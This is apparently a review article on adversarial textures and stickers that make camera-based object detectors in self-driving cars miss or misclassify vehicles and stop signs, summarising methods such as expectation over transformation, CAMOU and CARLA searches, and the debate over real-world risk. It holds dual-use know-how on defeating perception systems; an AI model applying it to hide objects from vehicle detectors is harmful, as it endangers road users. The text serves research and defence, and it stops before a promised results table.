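# Adversarial textures on three-dimensional objects and object detection in autonomous vehicles

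## How a car's cameras detect objects and what a texture can change

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use object detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and signs in camera images. An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each one a class, such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. An adversarial texture is a surface pattern, computed against a neural network, that makes a detector err about the object it covers. Since 2017, researchers have printed, painted and simulated these textures on cars, road signs and other solid objects to test whether changing only the surface can hide an object from a detector or change its class. The object keeps its shape and size, so a person looking at a textured car, for example, still sees a car with strange paintwork.

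Research on adversarial textures draws on computer graphics, because the pattern has to work from several sides of a three-dimensional object, and on security research, because someone who paints a car can rarely inspect the software in the cars behind it.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Many driving systems are modular, with separate programs that detect objects, track them over time, plan the car's path, and control the pedals and steering. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) built such a system from published parts in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Their system illustrates what happens to a single camera frame, such as one containing a parked car that juts into the lane ahead.

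The detector puts a box around the car and passes it to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one continuing object. Wang and colleagues used a Kalman filter for this, which predicts where the object should appear next and corrects the prediction with each new box. The planner uses the tracked objects and the lane to set a path and a speed. They used the planner from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The controller then turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. For speed they used a PID controller, a standard type that responds to the gap between target and actual speed, how much that gap has built up over time, and how fast it is changing. As the self-driving car moves, its camera takes the next frame from a new position.

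A texture changes only the pixels at the start of this chain. The tracker, planner and controller in this design work from the detector's boxes and never receive the image, so a detection error can affect braking. Often it does not, because a tracker can keep following an object through several frames in which the detector misses it, and a car with lidar or radar has a second measurement of the same object.

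One bad frame changes little, because the camera takes many frames as the car approaches an object. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at 30 mph at about 15 m, and their filming began at 45 m. A car at that speed travels from 45 m to 15 m in a little over two seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes some 67 frames.

### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A box is defined by four numbers, for instance the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. The class comes from a fixed list that the network learned in training, and the confidence is a number between 0 and 1.

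Detectors come in two main designs. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family predict boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass, which usually makes them faster and somewhat less accurate. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they work for Ultralytics, which develops several YOLO versions.

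The detector's raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects in the scene. A confidence threshold removes the doubtful ones, and 0.5 is a common setting according to Aigents' *Object Detection Metrics*, an introductory blog post. Suppose the detector gives the parked car a box with a score of 0.82. The system reports a car, and the planner slows down or steers round it. If a texture on the car lowers the score to 0.38, the filter drops the box, and the planner receives the same list it would for an empty stretch of road. Any texture that lowers the score by more than 0.32 would have this effect. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover the car, but it would also let through more boxes on shadows and billboards.

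Most detectors also have to remove duplicates, since they usually produce several overlapping boxes for one car. Non-maximum suppression does this by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating with the highest-scoring box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Jocher and colleagues describe some newer detectors (YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the DETR family) that learn to output one box per object and skip this step.

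Duplicate boxes make the attacker's work harder, because the texture has to lower the score of every candidate box on the object. If it lowers the best box on a car to 0.38 but leaves a neighbouring box at 0.74, the second box passes both filters and the system still reports a car.

### Four ways for the output to go wrong

In the example above, the detector misses the object, which is the goal in most studies. A texture can also change the object's class while leaving its box in place. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing such attacks in simulation, includes a vehicle texture computed to make a detector label the car a suitcase. The planner would still receive an obstacle at that position, but the label would give no indication that it might pull out into traffic.

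A texture can also displace the box, so that its position or size no longer fits the object. A system that judges distance from a single camera depends on the box, and if the box is too small, the system can overestimate the distance to the object. Finally, a pattern can make the system detect an object that isn't there. For example, the system might detect a pedestrian in the paint on the back of a van, causing the car behind to brake unnecessarily.

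The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a particular wrong answer such as "suitcase", from untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as success. Targeted attacks are harder because an untargeted attack only has to weaken the correct answer.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

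Adversarial textures grew out of work on adversarial examples in ordinary digital images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles an original sample but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. In the classic form, the attacker adds a small change δ to an image x and keeps the size of δ below a limit ε so that people don't notice it.

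The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image in one step. The attacker computes the gradient g of the network's error with respect to the original image x, then sets the new image to x + ε · sign(g). This shifts each pixel's value up or down by ε, in the direction that increases the error. Stronger methods repeat this in many small steps, and most adversarial textures are made with the same kind of search.

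Most adversarial textures are not designed to be imperceptible. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that a physical pattern needs strong contrasts for a camera to pick it up. In *ALLUDE*, the limit ε on colour change is 256, which allows any change on the usual scale of 256 colour levels.

The attacker needs access to the network's internals to compute the gradient. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack, and NIST defends the study of such attacks as a test against the worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit images and see the network's outputs. NIST places gray-box attacks between the two. In a gray-box attack, the attacker may know the network's architecture, for example, but not the values it learned.

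Someone who paints a car to affect passing traffic nearly always faces a black-box detector, and usually cannot submit test images to it either. The attacker must therefore rely on transfer, which means computing the pattern on a network that is open to inspection and using it against another. The pattern often works on the second network to some degree. One explanation, reported by NIST, is that networks trained for the same task have partly intersecting boundaries between classes. Vehicle studies commonly imitate this situation. For instance, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) computed its textures with full access to YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and then tested them on a range of other detectors as black boxes.

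### From changed pixels to a painted car

An attacker can change a digital image only with access to the data between the camera and the network. Anyone with that access to a car's computer has easier ways to do damage, which is one reason researchers moved to patterns on the objects themselves.

The simplest such pattern is an adversarial patch, which is confined to a small, mostly flat area, such as a printed square on a tailgate. Wei and colleagues attribute the popularity of patches to their convenience, since the attacker usually just prints them. But a patch on the tailgate is not visible to a camera approaching from the side. A full-coverage texture, which many papers call adversarial camouflage, covers the object's whole visible surface, so part of the pattern is visible from every direction. It is also much harder to hide from people.

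Computing a texture that covers a whole object requires a digital model of the object. Graphics software stores a car as a mesh, a shape made of small polygons, usually triangles. The driver's door might consist of two hundred triangles. A UV map assigns each point of a flat image to a point on the mesh, much as a paper cut-out shows where each piece of a folded model will go. The letters u and v stand for the horizontal and vertical positions in the image. If the door occupies the lower left of the image, a red dot at u = 0.20, v = 0.35 might appear on the car just below the door handle. The wing next to the door may be in the opposite corner of the image, so a stripe that runs unbroken across both panels is two separate pieces in the image.

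The attacker's program changes the colours of the flat texture image, wraps it round the mesh, renders the car in a scene and passes the picture to the detector. If the renderer is differentiable, it also computes how each pixel of the picture would change if the texture changed, so the program can calculate the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the texture's colours.

The same texture file does not fit every 3D model of the same car. *ALLUDE* worked with two meshes of one Audi e-tron that had the same number of faces and differed only in their UV maps. Textures published for one UV map had to be converted to fit the other. A comparison that skips this conversion could test a scrambled pattern and wrongly make the original attack look weak.

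### Why solid objects are harder than images

An adversarial texture must still work after manufacturing, the scene and the camera have altered its appearance, whereas a changed digital image reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it.

The viewing angle determines which panels are visible and how much perspective compresses them. Cameras capture less detail at a distance. With a focal length equal to 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide spans 180 pixels at 10 m and 45 pixels at 40 m, where each pixel covers 4 cm of paint and anything finer blurs away. Sun, shade and reflections on glossy bodywork change the colours the camera records. Printers and paints cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and sensors add further errors. Another car, a pole or a pedestrian may cover the part of the pattern that most affects detection. To allow for this, *Towards Universal Physical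 Adversarial Attacks* (2026) repeatedly leaves out parts of the texture while computing it, which forces the pattern to spread across the car's sides.

Detectors pose difficulties for an attacker that image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, do not. Wei and colleagues note that a detector learns to locate objects as well as identify them, and can use the rest of the scene to do so. An object's size and its position on a road between lane markings are evidence that it is a car, whatever its paint.

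The standard way to handle changing conditions is expectation over transformation (EOT), which chooses a pattern by its average effect over many sampled views and conditions. Rendering software produces these samples, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* cites earlier research for the claim that the renderer's faithfulness to real scenes largely sets the upper limit on how well an attack can perform.

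### How studies measure success

Most papers on vehicle textures report AP@0.5, the detector's average precision when a predicted box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box to count as correct. A strong attack gives a low AP.

In a small example, a test set holds four cars and the detector outputs four boxes, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The box at 0.6 is on a hedge, the other three each match a different car, and the fourth car gets no box. Precision and recall are calculated after each box, going from the highest score to the lowest. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all cars found so far. After two boxes precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, and after four boxes both are 0.75. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Padilla, Netto and da Silva warn in *A Survey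 on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that the two ways of interpolating the curve give different results. The older way, which samples eleven levels of recall, gives 0.68 here.

AP@0.5 can miss some of the effects a texture may have. It depends on the order of the scores, not their level. Halving every score in the example leaves AP at 0.69, although a threshold of 0.5 would then drop all four boxes. AP@0.5 also allows large errors in position. A box of the right size can be off sideways by a third of its width, about 60 cm for the back of a car, and still reach an IoU of 0.5. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists an IoU of 0.75 as the strict setting, and the widely used COCO benchmark averages AP over ten IoU settings from 0.5 to 0.95.

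An AP figure also depends on the views used to compute it. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* uses images of a simulated car from eight elevations between 0° and 60°, taken every 2° around the full circle, for a total of 1,440 directions. Few of the views at 45° or 60° resemble what another car's camera would record. A fair test also needs controls, because any garish paint may confuse a detector a little. *ALLUDE* includes a car in stock paint and another covered in random noise.

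The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect. Wei and colleagues count only the objects that the detector finds without the attack. If a detector finds 200 plain cars but only 50 of them once they carry the texture, the rate is 75%. Other studies count differently, which can change the rate greatly.

Wang and colleagues filmed stop signs in nine distance bands between 4 m and 45 m. They report an overall success rate of 71.2% for one sticker attack against the detector YOLOv2, calculated as one minus the average detection rate over the nine bands. By the same calculation, a clean stop sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%. YOLOv2 detected neither sign beyond 20 m. In the two nearest bands, it detected the clean sign in every frame but missed the stickered one in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 m and in 10% at 5 to 10 m. Between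 10 and 20 m, it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

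## 2017–2018: the first physical attacks and the first dispute over whether they matter

The first road tests of adversarial patterns used stop signs, which are flat and easy to print, and started a dispute over whether such patterns matter. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that they probably do not, because a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and a pattern that works at one distance tends to fail at others. Another objection, raised a year later, was that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

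### Printed stop signs and a moving camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that an altered image can still fool a classifier after someone prints it and photographs the print. Lu and colleagues objected that a car's camera moves.

To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car, cut the signs out of 100 of the photographs and used three methods to alter each one so that YOLO would miss it. One was the fast gradient sign method, and the other two searched for a stronger alteration over many steps. All three worked on one picture at a time, without accounting for other views. The group then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

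At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered with the most effective method. At 1.5 m the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues attributed this to resolution, since the alterations against YOLO consisted of fine detail that a camera loses as it moves away.

The result at 1.5 m is weaker than it looks, because YOLO already missed 72% of the plain prints at that distance, leaving few detections for the attack to remove. The test distances were also short. If the printed sign filled the width of the sheet, 0.5 m and 1.5 m correspond to about 2 m and 5 m from a full-size sign, well within the braking distance of a car at 30 mph.

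The group also altered 30 signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, which produced coarser blotches. Although distance weakened fine patterns, it could make the coarser ones more effective. With the fast gradient sign method, the detection rate for these signs fell from 70% of the rate for plain prints at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m.

The group then fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered posters. On one drive it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the rest.

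From this they argued that an altered sign would fool a car only within a narrow range of distances. The attacks were weaker from afar, so the car would read the sign correctly in its first usable frames, and a rolling majority vote over recent frames would outweigh a few later errors. They proposed this vote but did not build it.

Lu and colleagues tested attacks of the time, none of them designed for a moving camera. They recognised this and ended by asking whether a pattern could stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

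### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such patterns exist, at least for image classifiers. They introduced EOT, in which the attacker looks for the texture x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the object's original texture and y is the wrong class that the attacker wants. Each t is one combination of viewing angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over values of t drawn at random from a range T that the attacker chooses. The first term is the average log-probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original, averaged over the same conditions, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

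An attacker who wants to hide a car from a detector would instead look for the texture that gives the lowest average confidence. Suppose the detector's confidence in three views is 0.05, 0.80 and 0.85 with texture A, and 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 with texture B. An attacker who tested only the first view would choose A, but one using EOT would choose B, because its average is 0.35 and A's is 0.57. At a threshold of 0.5, B hides the car in all three views and A in only one.

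A low average does not guarantee success in every view. A third texture with confidences of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 averages 0.32 and would beat B, although the detector would find the car in the last view. The logarithm in Athalye and colleagues' formula makes this less likely, because one view with a very low probability for the wanted class sharply lowers the average of the logarithms.

For solid objects, the transformation t includes rendering the texture on a 3D model. Athalye and colleagues used a simple renderer in which, for a fixed pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is then Mx + b, where x is the texture, the matrix M determines which parts of the texture appear where, and b is the background. This makes the gradient easy to compute. The program calculated a new M and b for each pose, averaged the gradient over 40 poses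 at a time, changed the texture slightly and repeated.

### The 3D-printed turtle

The group used EOT to design a toy turtle that a standard classifier, Inception-v3, would label a rifle. They made it on a commercial colour 3D printer and photographed it 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs, correctly in 10 and as something else in 31. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In simulation, 200 textures on ten 3D models produced the intended class in 83.4% of views on average, though the rate was far lower for some textures.

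*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes the turtle as perhaps the first adversarial texture on a complex 3D shape to work from different angles in the real world. Later work on vehicle textures uses the same basic procedure but replaces the turtle with a car and the classifier with a detector.

The turtle resolved Lu and colleagues' objection about viewing angle but hardly tested their objection about distance. The furthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas a car approaching from 45 m to 15 m cuts the distance to a third. Athalye and colleagues also found that a texture generally needs a stronger and more visible change to work across a wider range of conditions.

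### From classifiers to detectors

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed black and white stickers for a stop sign, using photographs taken at various distances and angles as well as simulated variations. They restricted the pattern to small areas shaped like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A sign classifier labelled the stickered sign as the intended wrong class, such as a speed limit of 45, in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they analysed from a moving car.

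However, the researchers cropped the sign from each frame and resized the crop to 32 × 32 pixels, so the classifier never had to find the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues thought that the cropping explained much of the difference. A tight crop enlarged to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector draws its own box, usually a little off-centre, so its classification stage receives the pattern shifted and rescaled from frame to frame, along with the road and the pole around the sign. They concluded in October 2017 that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector, but allowed that one might exist.

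Two months later, members of the same group produced one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry took frames from 12 videos of a car approaching stop signs, marked the sign's corners by hand in each frame, and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across all of them. Three patterns worked when added to videos digitally. When they printed the patterns and fixed them to a real sign, the two milder ones made little difference overall. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the third pattern, which barely looks like a stop sign, in 78 of 209 frames (37%). It detected a plain sign nearby in 151 of 205 frames (74%), even though that sign was smaller.

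The third pattern worked best at far and medium distances, where the group's July argument implied it would fail. In those frames, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 22 of 140 frames and the plain one in 88 of 136. Close up, it detected the altered sign in 56 of 69 frames. A large, coarse pattern remains visible at a distance. If the detector recognizes the sign only when the car is close, the car may have too little room to brake.

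Lu and colleagues needed large changes to fool detectors, which suggested to them that the box-drawing step gives detectors some natural protection. Their attempts to confine the pattern to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

### Stronger results against detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, did succeed in hiding stop signs from a detector, YOLOv2, with stickers. YOLOv2 divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, or 1,805 in total. The researchers searched for a sticker pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign probability among all the boxes. Early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu's group had expected, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, which fixed the problem. They also penalised sharp differences between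 neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from further away.

They tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector detected no stop sign. They computed the patterns using only YOLOv2, so the figures for Faster R-CNN measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
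|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Two details of the set-up favour the attack. The Faster R-CNN program ignored any box with a confidence below 80%, so a sign recognised with 70% confidence counted as missed. The results also include no plain sign for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these frames the detectors would have missed anyway. The videos began only 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, which is again inside the braking distance at 30 mph.

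In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) ran a better-controlled test. They adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN by averaging the attack over all the regions that the network proposes. Because the step that discards surplus regions has no usable gradient, in each round of the search they ran the network to select regions, then held that selection fixed while they improved the pattern. They altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

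Indoors, Chen and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. One pattern, meant to make Faster R-CNN label the sign as a person, did so in 87% of the photographs, and the detector failed to report a stop sign in 93%. All three of their stronger patterns failed at 60° to the side, an angle that the search had not simulated.

For the outdoor test, the researchers put a real stop sign next to the altered one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Out of 405 frames, it recognised the sign with the "person" pattern as a stop sign in one, classified it as a person in 190 and did not detect it in 214. The other two drives used different patterns and lasted 445 and 367 frames, and the detector never recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in either.

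These drives contradict the claim that a pattern can work only at one distance. They are also a best case for the attacker, who had full access to the network. When Chen and colleagues gave the indoor photographs to seven other detectors, the pattern with no target class did badly. Six detectors found the stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12. The "person" pattern transferred better, but four detectors still found the sign in at least 11 photographs. Chen and colleagues also doubted that a real driving system would use an off-the-shelf detector trained to recognise sports balls. Later tests on commercial sign recognition addressed this doubt.

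### What a majority vote can do

Eykholt and colleagues also used the new results to answer the argument about voting across frames. They said that a real system would probably rely on most of its recent frames, and that their patterns hid the sign in most frames.

A majority vote over several frames amplifies whichever result is more common. If a detector misses the sign in 72.5% of frames, as YOLOv2 did with the poster outdoors, a vote over nine frames goes wrong about 93% of the time, assuming for simplicity that the frames are independent. If it misses the sign in 40.2% of frames, as Faster R-CNN did outdoors, the vote goes wrong only about 27% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and errors come in runs, so a short vote is less useful than these figures suggest. The example still shows why transfer between detectors matters so much, since the same poster would usually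 defeat the vote with YOLOv2 but not with Faster R-CNN.

Real systems use tracking, which is more elaborate than a vote. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of how to detect such attacks on self-driving cars, found that tracking makes the attacks harder but leaves the car vulnerable to carefully made examples. Eykholt and colleagues had not settled how the attacks affect a complete control system, and for stop signs the question stayed largely open until Wang and colleagues ran driving tests in 2023.

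### Knocking the sign over

By mid-2018, there was good evidence that a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a known detector. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked why an attacker would do this. They mainly criticised the large literature on defences, in which well over fifty papers assumed that the attacker could make only small changes to a given image. The stop sign was perhaps the most common example these papers gave of why such changes were dangerous.

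Gilmer and colleagues compared adversarial patterns with simpler ways to make cars run a stop sign. An attacker can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and already happen. They work in any light, from any angle and against every detector, whereas an adversarial pattern takes expertise and may not transfer to the detector in the car.

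They also argued that the car needs protection against missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and no detector finds every sign. A car that can cope with these situations can also cope with an attack that only hides a sign from the detector. Defending the detector against tiny changes would not help with a fallen sign, and could do harm if it made the detector less accurate on ordinary signs.

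The argument about small changes has held up well, since every successful attack on a detector described above used a plainly visible pattern. Yan and Yin still opened their 2025 review by describing adversarial changes as imperceptible and a huge risk to automated driving.

The argument is less conclusive against physical attacks in general. One reply is that an attack can be concealed. Eykholt and colleagues designed their 2017 stickers to look like the graffiti that people routinely ignore on signs. Drivers and road crews would notice a fallen sign, but a sign with two stickers might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, and disputed only that an attacker must be undetectable. How useful concealment is depends on the sign, and Wei and colleagues note that patterns on traffic signs are very noticeable because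 the signs are so uniform. Their survey also describes short-lived attacks that use light instead of print, which an attacker could switch off afterwards.

Another reply is that a pattern can affect machines but not people. Chen and colleagues expected a human driver to notice something odd about their signs but still read them as stop signs. A bag over the sign, by contrast, affects everyone. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to discredit or disrupt automated cars in particular, but much less to one who just wants a crash.

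Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that caused YOLOv2 to detect stop signs where there were none, on a bare wall and a cupboard, in 25% to 79% of frames depending on the video. They describe these results as preliminary. A printed picture of a stop sign would be easier to make and would probably have the same effect, but passers-by would recognise it.

The remaining defence of the research does not depend on attackers. Chen and colleagues presented their method as a way to test whether safety-critical systems have this weakness. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying adversarial examples for reasons other than security, as long as researchers stated those reasons and measured success against them.

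### Signs and vehicles

The stop-sign argument is weaker when the adversarial texture is on a vehicle. Knocking over a stop sign removes the warning but leaves the danger from crossing traffic. A parked van is itself the obstacle that another car might hit, so taking it away also removes the danger. The attacker therefore lacks the simple alternative to a texture that made the objection so strong for signs.

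Leaving an unlit vehicle or an obstacle on a dark road is another easy way to cause a collision. Like the bag over the sign, it also endangers human drivers, but an attacker who doesn't mind that has little reason to compute a texture.

The point about missing signs also changes when the missed object is a vehicle. A car that reaches a junction where the stop sign is missing can still detect the junction and its traffic, and a map may show that a sign should be there. A planner that receives no box for a van in its lane has no comparable reason to slow down. Still, detectors sometimes miss ordinary vehicles too, so designers need a second way to detect them. This is easier for vehicles than for signs, because lidar can measure the bulk of a van whatever its paint, while the meaning of a sign lies mostly in its colours and letters.

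Lu's argument about distance is also weaker for vehicles. A car approaches and passes a stop sign within seconds, but it may follow another car for many minutes at nearly the same distance and angle, so a pattern that works only within a narrow range could work in most of the frames. For a parked car or oncoming traffic, the distance changes quickly, so the original argument applies.

Attacking with a textured vehicle would be more expensive and riskier than putting stickers on a sign. Two stickers take minutes to apply and are hard to trace. A full-coverage texture requires wrapping or painting a whole car, which can usually be traced to its owner by its number plate, and anyone inside would be in the collision too. A parked vehicle or an unoccupied trailer is therefore a more plausible carrier. The texture is also harder to conceal than stickers on a sign, although Chen and colleagues suggested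 that people might mistake adversarial patterns on everyday objects for artwork, and cars with loud advertising wraps are common.

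## 2019–2020: searching for vehicle textures in driving simulators

The next studies put textures on whole vehicles. In their survey, Wei and colleagues list two attacks on vehicle detection among the main methods from before 2021, and both used a simulator to search for the texture. In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would perform. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked.

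Researchers moved from signs to cars partly for legal reasons. In *Learning Transferable Representations for Visual Recognition*, a dissertation that reprints the CAMOU study, Zhang (2020) points out that defacing a stop sign is a crime in the United States but painting a car is not. Self-driving cars were only part of the motive; the chapter on CAMOU opens with the question of whether paint could hide a car from surveillance cameras.

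Cars are also a harder test of the attack than stop signs. *CCA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports 43,867 cars and 1,983 stop signs in the training set of MS COCO, a photo collection widely used to train detectors. A detector trained on so many different cars should be less sensitive to unusual paint.

### Realistic pictures without a gradient

Painting and photographing a real car for every trial would take too long and cost too much, so both groups used Unreal Engine 4, software for making video games. It draws a car with realistic light and shadow, and a program can repaint the car at will. But the engine doesn't provide the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the paint.

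The attacker needs to know how the score V changes with the texture c. The texture affects the score only through the picture I, so the gradient has two factors:

∂V/∂c = ∂V/∂I · ∂I/∂c

An attacker with access to the detector's internals can compute the first factor. The second factor describes how each pixel of the picture changes with the paint. It is easy to compute for a stop sign, because a short formula describes how a flat surface looks from any angle. A car is harder because its panels curve, hide one another, reflect the sky and cast shadows. The game engine computes all of these effects but outputs only the finished picture.

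A program could estimate the gradient by changing one number in the texture at a time and drawing the car again. A texture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels has about 12.6 million colour values, so with 16 views a single step of the search would require about 200 million pictures. Both groups therefore used patterns of only 16 × 16 pixels, which have 768 colour values, and repeated them over the car. They also treated the detector as a black box.

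### CAMOU's imitation network

Zhang and colleagues adapted EOT to look for the pattern c that minimises

E[V_t(c)]

Here V_t(c) is the detector's score for the painted car under one set of viewing conditions t.

To get a gradient, they could have trained a network to imitate the simulator's pictures. Zhang judged this too difficult, since the best networks of the time could draw only simple objects without a background. A score is a single number and much easier to predict. CAMOU therefore combines the simulator and the detector into one black box and trains a "clone network" to imitate the result. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes it, the clone receives the pattern, the vehicle and the background, and outputs an estimate of the detection score. The search then runs in a loop:

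1. Paint the simulated car with a set of patterns, run the detector on the pictures and record the scores.
2. Train the clone to predict these scores.
3. Use the clone's gradient to find a pattern with a lower predicted score, averaged over many scenes.
4. Test this pattern in the simulator, add its true scores to the training data and return to step 2.

The last step is necessary because the clone is reliable only for patterns similar to those it was trained on. Suppose it predicts a score of 0.2 for an orange and green pattern, but the real detector gives the car 0.8. Without the check, the search would stop there, at a pattern that works only against the clone. The check corrects the clone, and the search moves on to other patterns.

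The group tested mainly on a detailed model of a 2015 Toyota Camry, and also on a generic SUV. They painted only the parts of the body that an owner may legally paint, leaving the windows, lights, grille and tyres unpainted. The cameras stood between 5.5 m and 21 m from the car and up to 4 m above the ground, and the group used 16 camera positions only for testing. The far cameras were also the highest, so their view was closer to a surveillance camera's than to the view from another car.

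The group attacked Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and a version of YOLOv3, using plain colours and random patterns as controls. In one example, Mask R-CNN detected the Camry in plain paint and in a random pattern but missed it in the learned one. Zhang and colleagues report that their patterns hid the vehicle in many test cases. They also report some success on the other vehicle, against the other detector and in a rural landscape, where they reused the pattern from the city without further training.

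Zhang also examined which parts of the image most affected Mask R-CNN's score. They were mainly on the upper body: the roof, bonnet, boot and windows. An attacker who leaves the windows clear therefore cannot change some of the areas that the detector uses.

Wu and colleagues tried to rebuild the clone without the original code, which was not public. Their version matched the real scores only within a small range of colours, and its gradients were useless after a few steps. Hu and colleagues, who included Zhang, saw two weaknesses in the design. The clone and the pattern depend on each other, so the search can get stuck on a poor pattern. The simulator also adds some randomness to its pictures, which a clone that gives a single fixed answer cannot reproduce. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto (2023) later rebuilt CAMOU with the original clone design to compare it with newer attacks.

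### Searching over mosaics in CARLA

Wu and colleagues, whose work Toyota supported, did without the clone and the gradient. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine 4. It comes with maps and vehicle models, and a short program can set the scene, change a car's texture and place cameras around it. It is convenient for testing because other researchers can load the same car and compare two textures in otherwise identical pictures. CARLA can also simulate driving, but they used it only to take still pictures.

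Vehicle textures in CARLA measure 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. The group filled one from a 16 × 16 pattern by enlarging each pixel into a square block and repeating the enlarged pattern in rows and columns. With blocks 32 pixels wide, for example, the pattern measures 512 × 512 and fits into the texture 16 times. The blocks are large enough to be visible at a distance, and the repetition keeps part of the pattern in view of every camera.

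The search began with 100 random patterns. The program painted each one on the car, took pictures from 16 positions, ran the detector and averaged the highest "car" score from each picture. It kept the 20 patterns with the lowest averages and continued from the best five.

The program made 20 variants of each starting pattern with slightly different colours. If the best variant beat the current pattern, the program adopted it and made the next 20 variants by changing the colours in the same direction by varying amounts. For instance, if a cell had become redder and darker, the next variants made it redder and darker still. If no variant was better, the program tried a new random direction. After three such steps from each starting pattern, it made larger random changes to the whole pool to keep the search from getting stuck, then began another round.

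Five rounds were enough because progress had slowed by then. Not counting the larger random changes, the search tested 1,500 variants in 24,000 pictures, whereas computing one gradient of the full texture would take 200 million.

### How much the search added

The attack targeted Light-Head R-CNN, a two-stage detector trained on MS COCO. The search used views from 5 m and 8 m in eight directions. The test used 24 directions at 5, 8, 12 and 15 m, or 96 views in total. The table gives the share of these views in which the detector reported a car with a score of at least 0.5, which was 91% for a plain black car.

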